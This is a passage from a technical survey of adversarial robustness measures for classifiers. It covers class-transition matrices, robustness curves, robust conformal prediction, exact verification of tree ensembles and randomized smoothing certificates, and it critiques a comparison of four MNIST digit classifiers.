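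The average also doesn't show how the reachable classes are spread over the inputs. Suppose one ten-class classifier lets each of 100 inputs reach one wrong class, and another lets 20 of them reach five wrong classes each and the other 80 reach none. Both have a γv of 0.1, but robust accuracy is 0% for the first and 80% for the second.

Rare classes have little effect on γv. If 100 of 1,000 payments are fraudulent, all 100 can pass as legitimate, and no legitimate payment can move the other way, γv is only 0.05. The entry of 100% in the row for fraud would make the problem obvious.

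Much of this loss is easy to avoid. The searches already produce a list of reachable classes for each input, so a researcher can report, beside the table, the share of inputs whose only reachable class is the true one. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a search can miss reachable classes.

### Tables built from attacks and from distances

A more common kind of table records what the classifier predicts after each input is attacked once. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, build one from norm-bounded attacks. They put the true classes in the columns and set the diagonal to zero, so each column adds up to that class's error rate under attack. The table gives this rate directly for the attack used, whereas a TOR-CM row can only bound it. However, the table records only one prediction per input, so input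 C above would count as a 1 or a 2 but not both.

Jin and colleagues wanted to improve accuracy on the class that does worst. One CIFAR-10 network, trained with a standard defence called TRADES, classified 52.5% of attacked images correctly overall but only 23.2% of those in its weakest class. The weakest class on the training images was not always the weakest on the test images, so a row or column that looks bad in one sample may look better in another.

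To address this, they penalise the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. They prove that, with high probability, the worst class's error on new data is at most ν times the spectral norm on the training data, plus a term that depends on the network's weights and the amount of data. The constant ν is at most √K for K classes, or about 3.16 for ten classes, and in a million random ten-class matrices it was at most 1.16.

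However, random matrices tend to have errors in every class. If one class has all the errors, spread evenly over the nine other classes, its error rate is three times the spectral norm, so the norm is a poor guide to the worst class's error rate. In practice, the penalty still helped. After two more passes through the training data, accuracy under attack was 36.3% in the weakest class and 53.5% overall.

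Another table uses the probabilities that a classifier assigns to the classes. Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2024), in *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix*, construct it in four steps:

1. Average the probabilities for the correctly classified training digits of each class, and refine the averages with a clustering algorithm. This gives a typical output for each class.
2. For each pair of classes, find the test digit of the first class whose output is closest to the typical output of the second.
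3. Take the reciprocal of that distance, so that a short distance gives a high number.
4. Scale each row to add up to 1.

If the shortest distances from class 0 to three other classes are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, their reciprocals are 10, 5 and 2.5. Dividing each reciprocal by their sum gives entries of 57%, 29% and 14%. Distances of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 would give the same entries, so a fragile classifier and a much more robust one can have identical tables. The entries rank the likely confusions within a row, but despite the name, they are not probabilities or error rates.

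Each entry also depends on a single image, the one with the most extreme output. Sikar and colleagues computed the table from 1.21 million images: the 10,000 MNIST test digits, plus copies of them with 12 kinds of corruption at ten strengths. 9s classified as 7s did not have a high value in the table, although this was the most common error on the unaltered digits.

### Flip rates

The simplest summary is the flip rate, the share of inputs whose predicted class can change. It doesn't require true labels, because it only compares the classifier's predictions with each other. Among the five inputs above, the predictions for B, C and D can change, so the flip rate is 60%. The other 40% of predictions are stable, but the robust accuracy is only 20% because the prediction for E is wrong.

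A flip rate can also come with a guarantee. A certificate normally covers one input at a time, and randomized smoothing may need about 2,000 runs of the classifier to produce one. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace the certificate with a test that takes little compute and approves or rejects each prediction. They calibrate the test so that, on average over future inputs, at most a chosen share are approved even though a change has flipped their prediction.

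For ImageNet photographs, with a Euclidean radius of 0.14 and a limit of 5%, 56% of the photographs passed the faster test, compared with 70% for the full certificate. The error rate was 2.3%. The faster test took one run of the network instead of 1,950, although both methods needed another 50 runs to choose the label. As Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge, the guarantee does not apply to any particular input or class, so nearly all the flips could fall in one class without changing the overall rate.

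### Prediction sets that allow for changes

A classifier can also return a set of classes instead of a single one. Conformal prediction chooses the set so that it contains the true class with a stated probability, such as 90%. It uses a calibration set of labelled inputs that were not used in training. Each calibration input gets a score for its true class, such as the probability the classifier assigned to that class. The set for a new input contains every class that scores at least a threshold. With 99 calibration inputs and a target of 90%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest calibration score.

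Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and the classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 0.60 for "cat", 0.25 for "dog", 0.10 for "fox" and 0.05 for "wolf". The set then contains "cat" and "dog".

The 90% guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration inputs, and deliberate changes break this assumption. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Gendler and others showed in 2022 that ordinary prediction sets miss the true class too often when inputs are changed by a small Euclidean distance. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reports the same failure on CIFAR-10, where sets built to allow for the changes still included the true class often enough.

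These robust sets rely on a bound on how far an allowed change can move any score. If the bound is 0.08, a class that now scores 0.07 might have scored 0.15 before the change. The set must therefore include every class that scores at least 0.07, which adds "fox" to the example. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) calls a score adjusted in this way a conservative score, and notes that robust methods in general depend on estimating it tightly.

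Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) point out in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* that the classifier receives the changed input, so the bound must work backwards to cover every original that could have led to it. The direction makes no difference with a norm ball. But if an attacker can add three items to a list and remove one, recovering the original may take three removals and one addition. Direction also matters when the cost of a change depends on it, as it can for Kireev and colleagues.

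A reachable set contains the classes that the classifier might predict after a change to a known original, while a robust prediction set contains the classes that might be true, given an input that someone may already have changed. A large set is a bad sign in both cases. A prediction set that contains every class always includes the true one but gives the user no information. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski found that earlier methods returned such sets at larger radii or higher target probabilities. Their method gives small sets on CIFAR-10 from about 150 noisy copies of each image, while earlier methods needed around 10,000.

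Most of these methods use norm balls, but some cover structured changes. In *CP²*, van der Linden, Timans and Bekkers (2025) handle rotated and flipped images by estimating each object's pose and using it in the conformal procedure. For network traffic, *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) computes the score only from quantities that the attacker's changes don't affect, so the score stays the same and the guarantee holds without a bound. However, the method identifies those quantities from data, because nobody has published how the traffic features depend on one another, and a wrong choice would invalidate the guarantee. The method may also have to discard useful information.

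### Curves over many budgets

Reachable sets, attack tables and robust prediction sets all depend on the budget, and the ranking of classifiers can too. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert and Göpfert (2019) proposed plotting robustness at every budget instead of reporting it at just one. The calculation needs only one number per input, the smallest budget at which the classifier gets it wrong. Robust accuracy at any budget is the share of inputs for which this number is above that budget.

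*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) compared CIFAR-10 networks trained in different ways to resist small changes. The table gives the share of test images for which the classifier misclassified the original or an altered version.

| Largest change to any colour value | Adversarial training | Training with a robust loss | Wide margins plus adversarial training | Wide margins in several norms |
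|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 38% | 43% | 42% | 54% |
| 4/255 | 68% | 57% | 63% | 74% |
| 8/255 | 92% | 73% | 84% | 91% |

Adversarial training ranks first at the smallest budget, third at the middle one and last at the largest. Risse and colleagues also prove that, for any two lists with no budget in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers for which one classifier is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other is more robust at every budget on the second. Yet of 22 papers on robustness from three recent conferences, 12 reported results for only one budget.

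The ranking of more recent classifiers also changes with the budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers at a range of Euclidean budgets, and 17 moved by at least five places. All ten of their ImageNet classifiers moved by at least two places when the budget limited the largest pixel change. For that norm, though, they saw only one pair of curves cross beyond the standard budget, so most of the reordering seems to happen at smaller budgets.

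Scionis and colleagues also reduce each curve to a single score. They divide the area under it by the area for an imaginary classifier that does as well on each image as the best real one, so the score depends on which classifiers are compared. A single score removes the need to choose a budget, but it averages over budgets. A classifier with 90% robust accuracy up to a budget of 1 and none beyond it has the same area as one with 45% up to a budget of 2 and none beyond that. Scionis and colleagues recommend looking at the part of the curve that matters for the task.

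Every entry of a TOR-CM can be plotted as a curve in the same way, since its value at any budget is the share of cutoffs at or below that budget. For their digit experiments, Kuriabov and colleagues print tables at budgets of 120, 350 and 700, chosen to allow few, some and many moves. The recorded cutoffs could also be used to plot γv at every budget in between, without any new searches. This would show whether one classifier is more vulnerable throughout or only beyond a certain budget.

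### Choosing the budgets that matter

A curve doesn't show which budgets are reasonable. When the budget is in dollars or degrees, the limit can be based on facts outside the data, such as how much a fraudster stands to gain. When the budget is a norm, Risse and colleagues suggest measuring how far apart the classes are. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel, then looked for the closest pair of images from different classes. That distance was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for German traffic signs. They conclude that robustness to changes of 0.3 is a reasonable demand for MNIST but impossible for the traffic signs.

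The conflict starts even earlier, when the budget reaches half the gap. An image midway between the two is then within the budget of both, and no classifier can give it both labels. For the traffic signs, half the gap is 0.035, or about 9/255, which is barely more than the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255.

These gaps are only upper bounds on the smallest change that alters the true class, since they come from images that happen to be in the dataset. The hand edits of Sharif and colleagues, for example, misled people while changing far fewer pixels than separate Goodfellow's 7 from his 9. A budget for the XA-L0 penalty has the same limitation. The penalty for turning one real digit into another is easy to calculate, but an edit with a smaller penalty may already change the true class.

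### Weighting harmful moves

γv counts all wrong classes equally. Sikar and colleagues give examples where the harm is very unequal. Calling a malignant tumour benign may delay treatment that the patient needs to survive, whereas the opposite mistake leads to anxiety and unnecessary procedures. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for an object may hit them, while one that mistakes an object for a pedestrian may only brake for no reason.

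To take this into account, we can give each move from class i to class j a harm hᵢⱼ and compute

weighted vulnerability = (sum of hᵢⱼ × Cᵢⱼ over all i ≠ j) / N.

Suppose two classifiers each examine scans of 100 malignant and 100 benign tumours, and that moving a malignant tumour to "benign" is ten times as harmful as the reverse:

| | Malignant scans that can reach "benign" | Benign scans that can reach "malignant" | γv | Weighted vulnerability |
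|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 5 | 30 | 0.0875 | 0.40 |
| Second classifier | 15 | 10 | 0.0625 | 0.80 |

The second classifier has the lower γv but twice the weighted vulnerability.

With more than two classes, the weighted sum can overstate the harm, because it can count several moves for the same input, which can end up in only one class. An alternative is to count only the most harmful class that each input can reach. In the four-class example, suppose a move from class 0 to class 1 has a harm of 1 and a move to class 2 has a harm of 10. The weighted sum is 0.74 × 1 + 0.14 × 10 = 2.14 per point. If every point that can reach class 2 can also reach class 1, counting only the worst move gives 0.60 × 1 + 0.14 × 10 = 2.00. If no point can reach both, the result stays at 2.14. The TOR-CM doesn't show whether the same points can reach both classes, so this calculation needs a list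 of reachable classes for each point.

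## What did the comparison of four digit classifiers find, and how far can it be trusted?

Kuriabov and colleagues used their table and its vulnerability score, γv, to compare four classifiers of handwritten digits. They concluded that a random forest was the most robust and a neural network clearly the least. The network's result is well supported, but the other three scores come from a less direct search, which probably missed many of the available moves.

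### The experiment and its results

The four classifiers were logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest and a convolutional neural network (CNN). The CNN was the most accurate on unaltered digits. The decision tree classifies an image through a series of yes-or-no tests on single pixels. Kuriabov and colleagues took 100 MNIST test images, ten of each digit, and searched from each image towards every digit. The table gives γv at three budgets, with the average number of wrong digits reachable per image in brackets.

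| Classifier | How they searched it | Budget 120 | Budget 350 | Budget 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | through a substitute | 0.106 (1.06) | 0.206 (2.06) | 0.278 (2.78) |
| Decision tree | through a substitute | 0.045 (0.45) | 0.073 (0.73) | 0.098 (0.98) |
| Random forest | through a substitute | 0.006 (0.06) | 0.016 (0.16) | 0.027 (0.27) |
| CNN | directly | 0.280 (2.80) | 0.737 (7.37) | 0.900 (9.00) |

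With 100 images and nine wrong digits for each, there are 900 possible moves. At the largest budget, the search found all 900 for the CNN, so its score of 0.900 is the highest possible. For the forest, it found 27 at that budget and only six at the smallest. Those six may just be ordinary mistakes by the forest, because misclassifying an unaltered image also counts as a move.

### Searching through a substitute

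The search follows the gradient, but a decision tree has no useful gradient, because its output stays constant until a pixel crosses a threshold and then jumps. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls gradients that are missing or wrong for such reasons "shattered". It examined nine published defences for neural networks and found that seven relied on shattered or otherwise misleading gradients. These defences had seemed robust because attacks that follow the gradient failed, but other attacks could still succeed.

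To work around the missing gradient, Kuriabov and colleagues used distillation, training a separate small neural network for each of the other three classifiers to reproduce the probabilities that classifier gave to the ten digits. They ran the search on this substitute, then gave the edited image to the original classifier and counted the move only if the original predicted the target digit.

The final check rules out false successes, but it can't recover successful edits that the search missed. If the search edits a 4 until the substitute labels it 9 but the forest still labels it 4, the attempt counts as a failure, even if a slightly different edit would have worked on the forest. Such failures are likely without the optional margin, because the search then tends to end at the substitute's decision boundary, where a small disagreement between the two models decides the outcome. These misses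 make the other three classifiers, but not the CNN, look more robust than they are.

A neural substitute can be a poor copy of a decision tree. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (*Transferability in Machine Learning*, 2016) trained neural substitutes for several MNIST classifiers by querying them for labels. With the method that needed the fewest queries, the substitutes agreed with most of the classifiers on 77% to 83% of test digits, but with a decision tree on only 49%. Kuriabov's substitutes learned from full probabilities rather than only labels, so they probably agreed more often. But agreement on ordinary digits doesn't guarantee agreement on edited ones.

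The same study also contains evidence in favour of substitutes. A decision tree misclassified 87% of the images that Papernot and colleagues had altered to mislead logistic regression. But the study counted any wrong digit as a success, whereas the class-transition matrix requires a particular one.

### Checking the decision tree without a search

The structure of a decision tree makes it possible to calculate which digits are reachable. Each series of questions ends at a leaf, which holds the prediction. In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) work out the range of values each pixel must have for an image to reach a given leaf. They move every pixel outside its range to the nearest end of the range and measure the change. Repeating this for all leaves with a different prediction gives the exact smallest change needed to alter the prediction, in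 time proportional to the size of the tree.

Chen and colleagues measured the largest change to any feature, but the method also works for Kuriabov's cost, because a larger change to a pixel never lowers that cost. Suppose a leaf for 9 requires pixel A to be above 0.5 and pixel B to be at most 0.3, and an image has A at 0.2 and B at 0.1. Raising A by just over 0.3 is enough to reach the leaf. The total cost is the squared distance, about 0.09, because a single changed pixel has no XA-L0 penalty.

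The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the squared distance plus the XA-L0 penalty needed to reach any leaf. Reaching a leaf k levels down depends on k pixel tests, so at most k pixels have to change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this adds at most k to the squared distance and k(k − 1) to the penalty, for a total of at most k².

| Budget | Leaves that every image can reach | Highest possible cost |
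|---|---|---|
| 120 | those in the first 10 levels | 100 |
| 350 | those in the first 18 levels | 324 |
| 700 | those in the first 26 levels | 676 |

The tree's reported γv at a budget of 700 is 0.098, but its true γv is 0.900, the same as the CNN's, if every digit has at least one leaf in the first 26 levels. A tree trained on MNIST's 60,000 training images would have to be extremely lopsided for some digit to have no leaf in those levels, so the search almost certainly missed about 800 of the 900 available moves. If every digit has a leaf in the first ten levels, which is plausible, the tree reaches the maximum score even at the smallest budget.

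### Exact searches on forests

A forest is harder to check, because one edit has to change the combined result of many trees. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no method is likely to solve every case quickly. They still solve many practical cases exactly by writing the forest as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear conditions in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Some unknowns record the answer to each question, and others record the leaf each tree reaches. The conditions keep these consistent and require the prediction to change. A standard solver then finds the smallest change to the input that meets the conditions. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out that if the solver reports no solution, no such change exists.

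Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven classifiers that told 2s from 6s, using 100 images that all of them classified correctly. They measured each change by the number of altered pixels, the total change, the Euclidean length and the largest change to any pixel. The forest and a set of boosted trees, which are small trees trained in sequence to correct earlier errors, were the least robust by all four measures. A neural network did better, which is the opposite of Kuriabov's ranking. But the search was exact for the trees and only approximate for the network, so this comparison may overstate the network's robustness.

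Rankings can also depend on how the size of a change is measured. Kantchelian and colleagues trained another set of boosted trees to resist changes to a few pixels. It became the most robust classifier by the number of altered pixels, but it was less robust than the ordinary boosted trees by the other three measures. A forest that is fragile under a norm might therefore be robust under the XA-L0 penalty.

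For very small changes, though, we can convert Euclidean length into a limit on Kuriabov's cost:

- The soft switch σ has a slope of at most 5, so the sum of its values is at most 5 times the total change.
- Over 784 pixels, the total change is at most √784 = 28 times the Euclidean length.
- The XA-L0 penalty is at most the square of the sum of the σ values, so it is at most (5 × 28)² = 19,600 times the squared length.

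The squared distance adds almost nothing to this, so the total for any edit with a Euclidean length of up to 0.078 is less than 120, however widely the edit is spread.

*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) found the exact smallest changes that led an MNIST forest with 400 trees to a wrong class, and they averaged 0.018 over 100 test digits. At most a quarter of the digits can have needed a change longer than 0.078, because any more would have raised the average above 0.019. At least 75 digits could therefore reach a wrong class within a budget of 120. Kuriabov and colleagues found six moves from 100 digits at that budget.

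The two forests differ, so this doesn't prove that Kuriabov's forest is equally fragile. Some of these tiny changes may be impossible in a stored image. A change of length 0.018 to a single pixel is less than five steps on the usual 255-step scale, and if the change is spread over several pixels, each one changes by less. Kuriabov's clipping would remove any change smaller than one step. The definition of the tolerance region allows such changes, but a practical test might reasonably exclude them.

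Searches that were not designed for trees can return changes much larger than the smallest one that alters the prediction. The table gives average results for MNIST classifiers, with each change measured on pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Classifier and measure | Search | Smallest change it found | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, largest pixel change | general attack using only predictions | 0.070 | 0.011 |
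| Boosted trees, Euclidean length | general attack using only predictions | 1.20 | 0.043 |
| Random forest, Euclidean length | random changes to a few pixels | 0.057 | 0.018 |
| Random forest, Euclidean length | search from leaf to leaf | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The first row comes from Chen and colleagues, and the other rows come from *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*. On the boosted trees, one general attack made a change 28 times as long as necessary. None of these attacks used a distilled substitute, so the table doesn't measure Kuriabov's error directly.

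### Evidence that forests can be robust

Another exact check casts less doubt on Kuriabov's result. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) tested an MNIST forest with 20 trees against noise in any 5 × 5 pixel window. The forest classified 93.8% of the unaltered digits correctly, and 75.2% of the digits stayed correctly classified under every allowed change. Rewriting a whole window uses at most about 352 of the budget of 700, so roughly 25 in every 100 digits could reach a wrong class within that budget. This is close to the 27 moves that Kuriabov and colleagues found, but it is only a minimum, because other edits within the budget need not fit in one window.

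Forests can be more robust than neural networks on other tasks too. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested detectors of network attacks by changing up to 42 features an attacker controls, such as the size and timing of packets. One search, designed for trees, tried values just above and below the trees' thresholds. At the largest budget Zaro considered realistic, the forest still detected more than 99% of the altered attacks, while the worst result for a convolutional network was 91%. An exact search confirmed the forest's score.

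That task has only two classes, and the attacker could change only about half of the features. The result means that a high score for a forest isn't necessarily caused by a flaw in the search, but we can't use it to compare the digit classifiers.

### Classes reached at every penalty weight

The CNN's scores have a different weakness. If the searches reached a class at every penalty weight, that class counts as reachable even at the smallest budget. Kuriabov and colleagues don't report which weights they used, so it is hard to tell how often this happened. The rule probably affects the CNN most, because its searches succeeded most often.

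The scores limit the possible error. Any move that the rule admits must already count at the smallest budget, 120, where the CNN has 280 moves. So at least 457 of its 737 moves at a budget of 350, and 620 of its 900 at a budget of 700, must come from edits whose measured cost was within the budget. Even 457 is more than twice logistic regression's total of 206. At a budget of 120, however, some or all of the CNN's 280 moves might exceed the budget.

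### Ten images per digit

Each entry in the matrices comes from only ten images. At the usual 95% confidence level, an entry of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%, even if the search finds every possible move. If a move is possible from 31% of all images of a digit, the chance that it is possible from none of ten sampled images is 0.69¹⁰, or about 2.4%.

| Images that allow the move | Range of true rates compatible with the result |
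|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |

The matrices therefore can't reliably show whether, for example, 4s move to 9 more often than 7s move to 1. The totals are more reliable because they combine all 100 images. At a budget of 700, every image could move to every wrong digit on the CNN, which implies that at least 96% of similar images could do so. The difference between the CNN's 900 moves and the forest's 27 is too large to be sampling error.

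The difference at the smallest budget, 45 moves for the tree and six for the forest, is less certain. One image can contribute up to nine moves, so all 45 could come from five unusual images. The results are also for particular trained models, and another forest might behave differently. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* found that larger and deeper sets of trees were considerably more robust to noise.

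### Which findings survive, and how to settle the ranking

The CNN result can be trusted at the two larger budgets. The CNN was the most accurate classifier on unaltered digits, yet at a budget of 700 the search could change its prediction for every image to every other digit. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that few classes are reachable, though this doesn't show whether the edited images still look like their original digits. The ranking of the four classifiers is unreliable, because the decision tree's score is almost certainly far too low and the scores for logistic regression and the forest are only lower limits.

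A rerun could compute the tree's score exactly by checking every leaf. Logistic regression has a usable gradient, so Kuriabov and colleagues could search it both directly and through its substitute, then compare the results to see how many moves the substitute misses. They could also search the CNN through a substitute to see how much of its apparent weakness comes from the direct search.

For the forest, exact methods can now find the smallest change to an input that makes it predict a chosen class. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these methods and notes that approximate ones can overstate the necessary change more than tenfold. Its test datasets have up to 59 features, far fewer than the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. Its measures of change also add up a separate amount for each feature, whereas the XA-L0 penalty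 depends on pairs of features.

One way around this is to search for the fewest pixels that must change to reach the class. If ten are enough, the class is reachable at a budget of 120, by the same calculation as for the tree. If more are needed, the class may still be reachable, because a compact or partial change to more than ten pixels could fit the budget.

The computation looks feasible for a forest of moderate size. The exact search on the 400-tree forest took 4.56 seconds per digit, so 900 searches would take a little over an hour. Larger forests could take much longer, since *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) found that the time rises steeply with the depth and number of trees. The leaf-to-leaf search took 0.057 seconds per digit and matched the exact average for Euclidean length, but it can't prove that a class is unreachable.

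The search with no budget that Pintor and colleagues recommend would also test the substitutes. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists a success rate below 100% in such a search as a warning sign of misleading gradients. Passing the test would not rule out misleading gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues built a counterexample that passes a standard list of such tests even though its apparent robustness comes mainly from misleading gradients.

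The rerun would also need the measured cost of every successful edit, several trained copies of each classifier, and more images. With 72 images per digit, an entry of zero would rule out a true rate above 5%, but ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 370 images per digit.

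## What can a search, a random sample and a certificate each show?

The comparison of digit classifiers relied on searches, which can show that a class is reachable but not that it is unreachable. Suppose the allowed changes are rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, and a classifier labels a handwritten 4 as a 9 only at angles between 21.2 and 21.4 degrees. A search that lands in this range proves that 9 is reachable. A random sample of 100 angles will miss the range 72% of the time, but it will correctly suggest that random rotations rarely change the prediction. No valid certificate can cover all the allowed rotations, because some of them change the prediction.

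| Evidence | What a success shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a class | The class is reachable | Nothing certain |
| Certificate against a class | The class is unreachable in the certified region | Nothing certain |
| Random sample | Roughly how often random changes lead to the class, and that it is reachable | Random changes rarely lead to the class, which may still be reachable |

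Searches and certificates together put limits on each entry of a class-transition matrix. Suppose that, out of 100 handwritten 4s, a search finds changes that make the classifier predict 9 for 12, and a certificate proves that no allowed change does so for another 70. The remaining 18 are undecided, so the true entry is between 12% and 30%. The entries of a matrix filled in by searches, such as the TOR-CM, are therefore at or below the true values, and those of a matrix that counts every move not ruled out by a certificate are at or above them. *LiST* (2026) notes that certificates give the lower limit on robust accuracy and attacks give the upper one. The limits hold only if both methods examine the same classifier and the same region.

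In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) call a method complete if it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. Such a method leaves no case undecided, but it is impractical for large networks. They also point out that a certified prediction is stable but may be wrong. If a classifier confidently labels a 4 as a 9, a certificate guarantees only that it will give nearby inputs the same label.

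### How often does a random change matter?

Many changes to an input are accidents, such as sensor noise or a data-entry error. For these, Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Robustness of Machine Learning Models Beyond Adversarial Attacks*, propose measuring "real-world robustness", the probability that the prediction stays the same. They estimate it in three steps:

1. Describe the likely changes to this particular input as a probability distribution.
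2. Draw many changed copies of the input from that distribution.
3. Run the classifier on each copy and count how many keep the original prediction.

The lender's classifier shows how much the distribution matters. The applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 16 scores 8 and needs 10. Suppose the recorded figures contain normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 2 for income and 1 for debt. If the errors are independent, the score has a standard deviation of 2.83 and the application crosses the boundary 24% of the time, so its real-world robustness is 0.76. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, they partly cancel. The distance to the boundary stays the same, but the score's standard deviation falls to 1.26 and the robustness rises to 0.94.

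Scher and Trügler conclude that the distance to the nearest counterfactual does not fully measure this kind of robustness. The boundary may also curve around one input and run straight past another. In tests on iris flowers and on radar measurements of the upper atmosphere, this distance ranked some inputs differently from a robustness estimate based on 10,000 samples per input. For the flowers, the results also depended on how the errors in different features were related.

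They recommend the method only for inputs with few features, because exploring a region with many features would take too many samples. But estimating a probability doesn't require exploring the whole region. If 1% of changes flip the prediction, 10,000 samples give a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, whether the input has four features or 3,000. The difficulty with photographs is describing realistic changes. *PRBench* (2025) provides a standard benchmark for this kind of probabilistic robustness.

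Rare failures are a different matter. If none of 10,000 samples flips the prediction, the true rate is probably below 0.03%, but an attacker needs only one input that works. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculate how easily random samples can miss it. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies at a distance ε from an input with n features. If we draw random points from a Euclidean ball of larger radius δ around the input, the chance that a point lies across the boundary is at most

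½ × (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For a digit with 784 pixels and a ball five times as wide as the distance to the boundary, this is about one in 18 million.

Sutton and colleagues also tested real networks. They attacked each image and, if the attack fooled the network, tried 2,000 random changes on that image. The table gives results for test images. The first three rows are medians over networks that each distinguished two classes. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing.

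| Images | Fooled by the attack | Of these, flipped by random changes up to 2 times as long | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 network | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 network | 97.1% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

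An image counts as flipped if any of the 2,000 random changes succeeded, so the chance that a single change succeeds is much lower than the share of images flipped. The formula for a flat boundary still underestimates that chance at the largest size. For CIFAR-10, it gives each random change a chance of at most one in ten million, so even 2,000 changes would almost never flip an image. At least one change succeeded for 40.6% of the images, so the real boundaries are probably far from flat at that distance. On the much larger ImageNet photographs, random changes almost always missed the weakness.

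### Randomized smoothing

Random samples can still produce a certificate if their votes decide the prediction. In randomized smoothing, a program makes many copies of an input and adds normally distributed noise to every feature, with standard deviation σ. It runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the class with the most votes. This voting procedure is a new, "smoothed" classifier. If pA is the top class's share of the votes and pB is the runner-up's, no change with a Euclidean length below

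radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the smoothed prediction. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1.

Suppose σ is 0.5, the top class has 80% of the votes and the runner-up has 19%. Their positions on the standard normal scale are 0.84 and −0.88, so the radius is 0.25 × 1.72 = 0.43.

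The formula works because noise blurs the original classifier's decisions. Brau and colleagues explain that moving the input by a distance r changes the position of each class by at most r/σ, whatever the original classifier does. A move of 0.43 can therefore lower the top class and raise the runner-up by at most 0.86 each, which would put both at −0.02. Any shorter move leaves the top class ahead.

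The noise is much longer than the changes that the certificate covers. For a CIFAR-10 photograph with 3,072 colour values, noise with σ = 0.5 is typically about 28 long, roughly 64 times the radius of 0.43. Sutton and colleagues object that finding even one misclassified copy could take an enormous number of samples. This is a problem when noise is used to look for weaknesses in the original classifier, but smoothing only requires an estimate of each class's share of the votes, which changes slowly as the input moves.

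The certificate therefore applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the original network may still have an adversarial example at a distance of 0.1. A search on the original network and a certificate for its smoothed version give limits for different matrices.

The exact shares are unknown, so the program estimates them from a finite number of copies. *RRISE* (2026) describes the usual method, which calculates a cautious lower limit for pA and gives all the remaining votes to a single rival. The radius then simplifies to σ × Φ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.5, a confidence level of 99.9% and 80 votes out of 100, the lower limit is about 65% and the radius about 0.2. With 80,000 votes out of 100,000, the radius rises to 0.41. At this noise level, even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies a radius of only about 1.9.

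This precision takes a lot of computation. *RRISE* reports that the paper introducing this certificate used up to 100,000 copies per ImageNet image, which amounts to more than 1,500 hours of GPU time for 50,000 images.

### A separate radius for each wrong class

The usual radius protects against every wrong class at once, so the closest rival determines it. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, instead calculate a radius for each wrong class j:

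radius against j = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pj)),

where pj is that class's share of the votes. In the example above, suppose the remaining 1% of the votes go to a third class. Its position is −2.33, so the radius against it is 0.25 × 3.17 = 0.79, almost twice the usual radius.

The ordinary certificate for the smoothed classifier ends at a Euclidean distance of 0.43, but we can rule out a change to the third class at any distance below 0.79. At a distance of 0.6, for example, the prediction may change to the runner-up but not to the third class.

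Xin and colleagues also calculate a radius against a group of harmful classes, using the largest vote share in the group. Since the exact shares are unknown, they combine a lower limit for the top class with upper limits for the harmful ones. Estimating more quantities makes each limit a little looser, so the new radius can be smaller than the usual one. The program calculates both and keeps the larger.

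### Certified class-pair matrices

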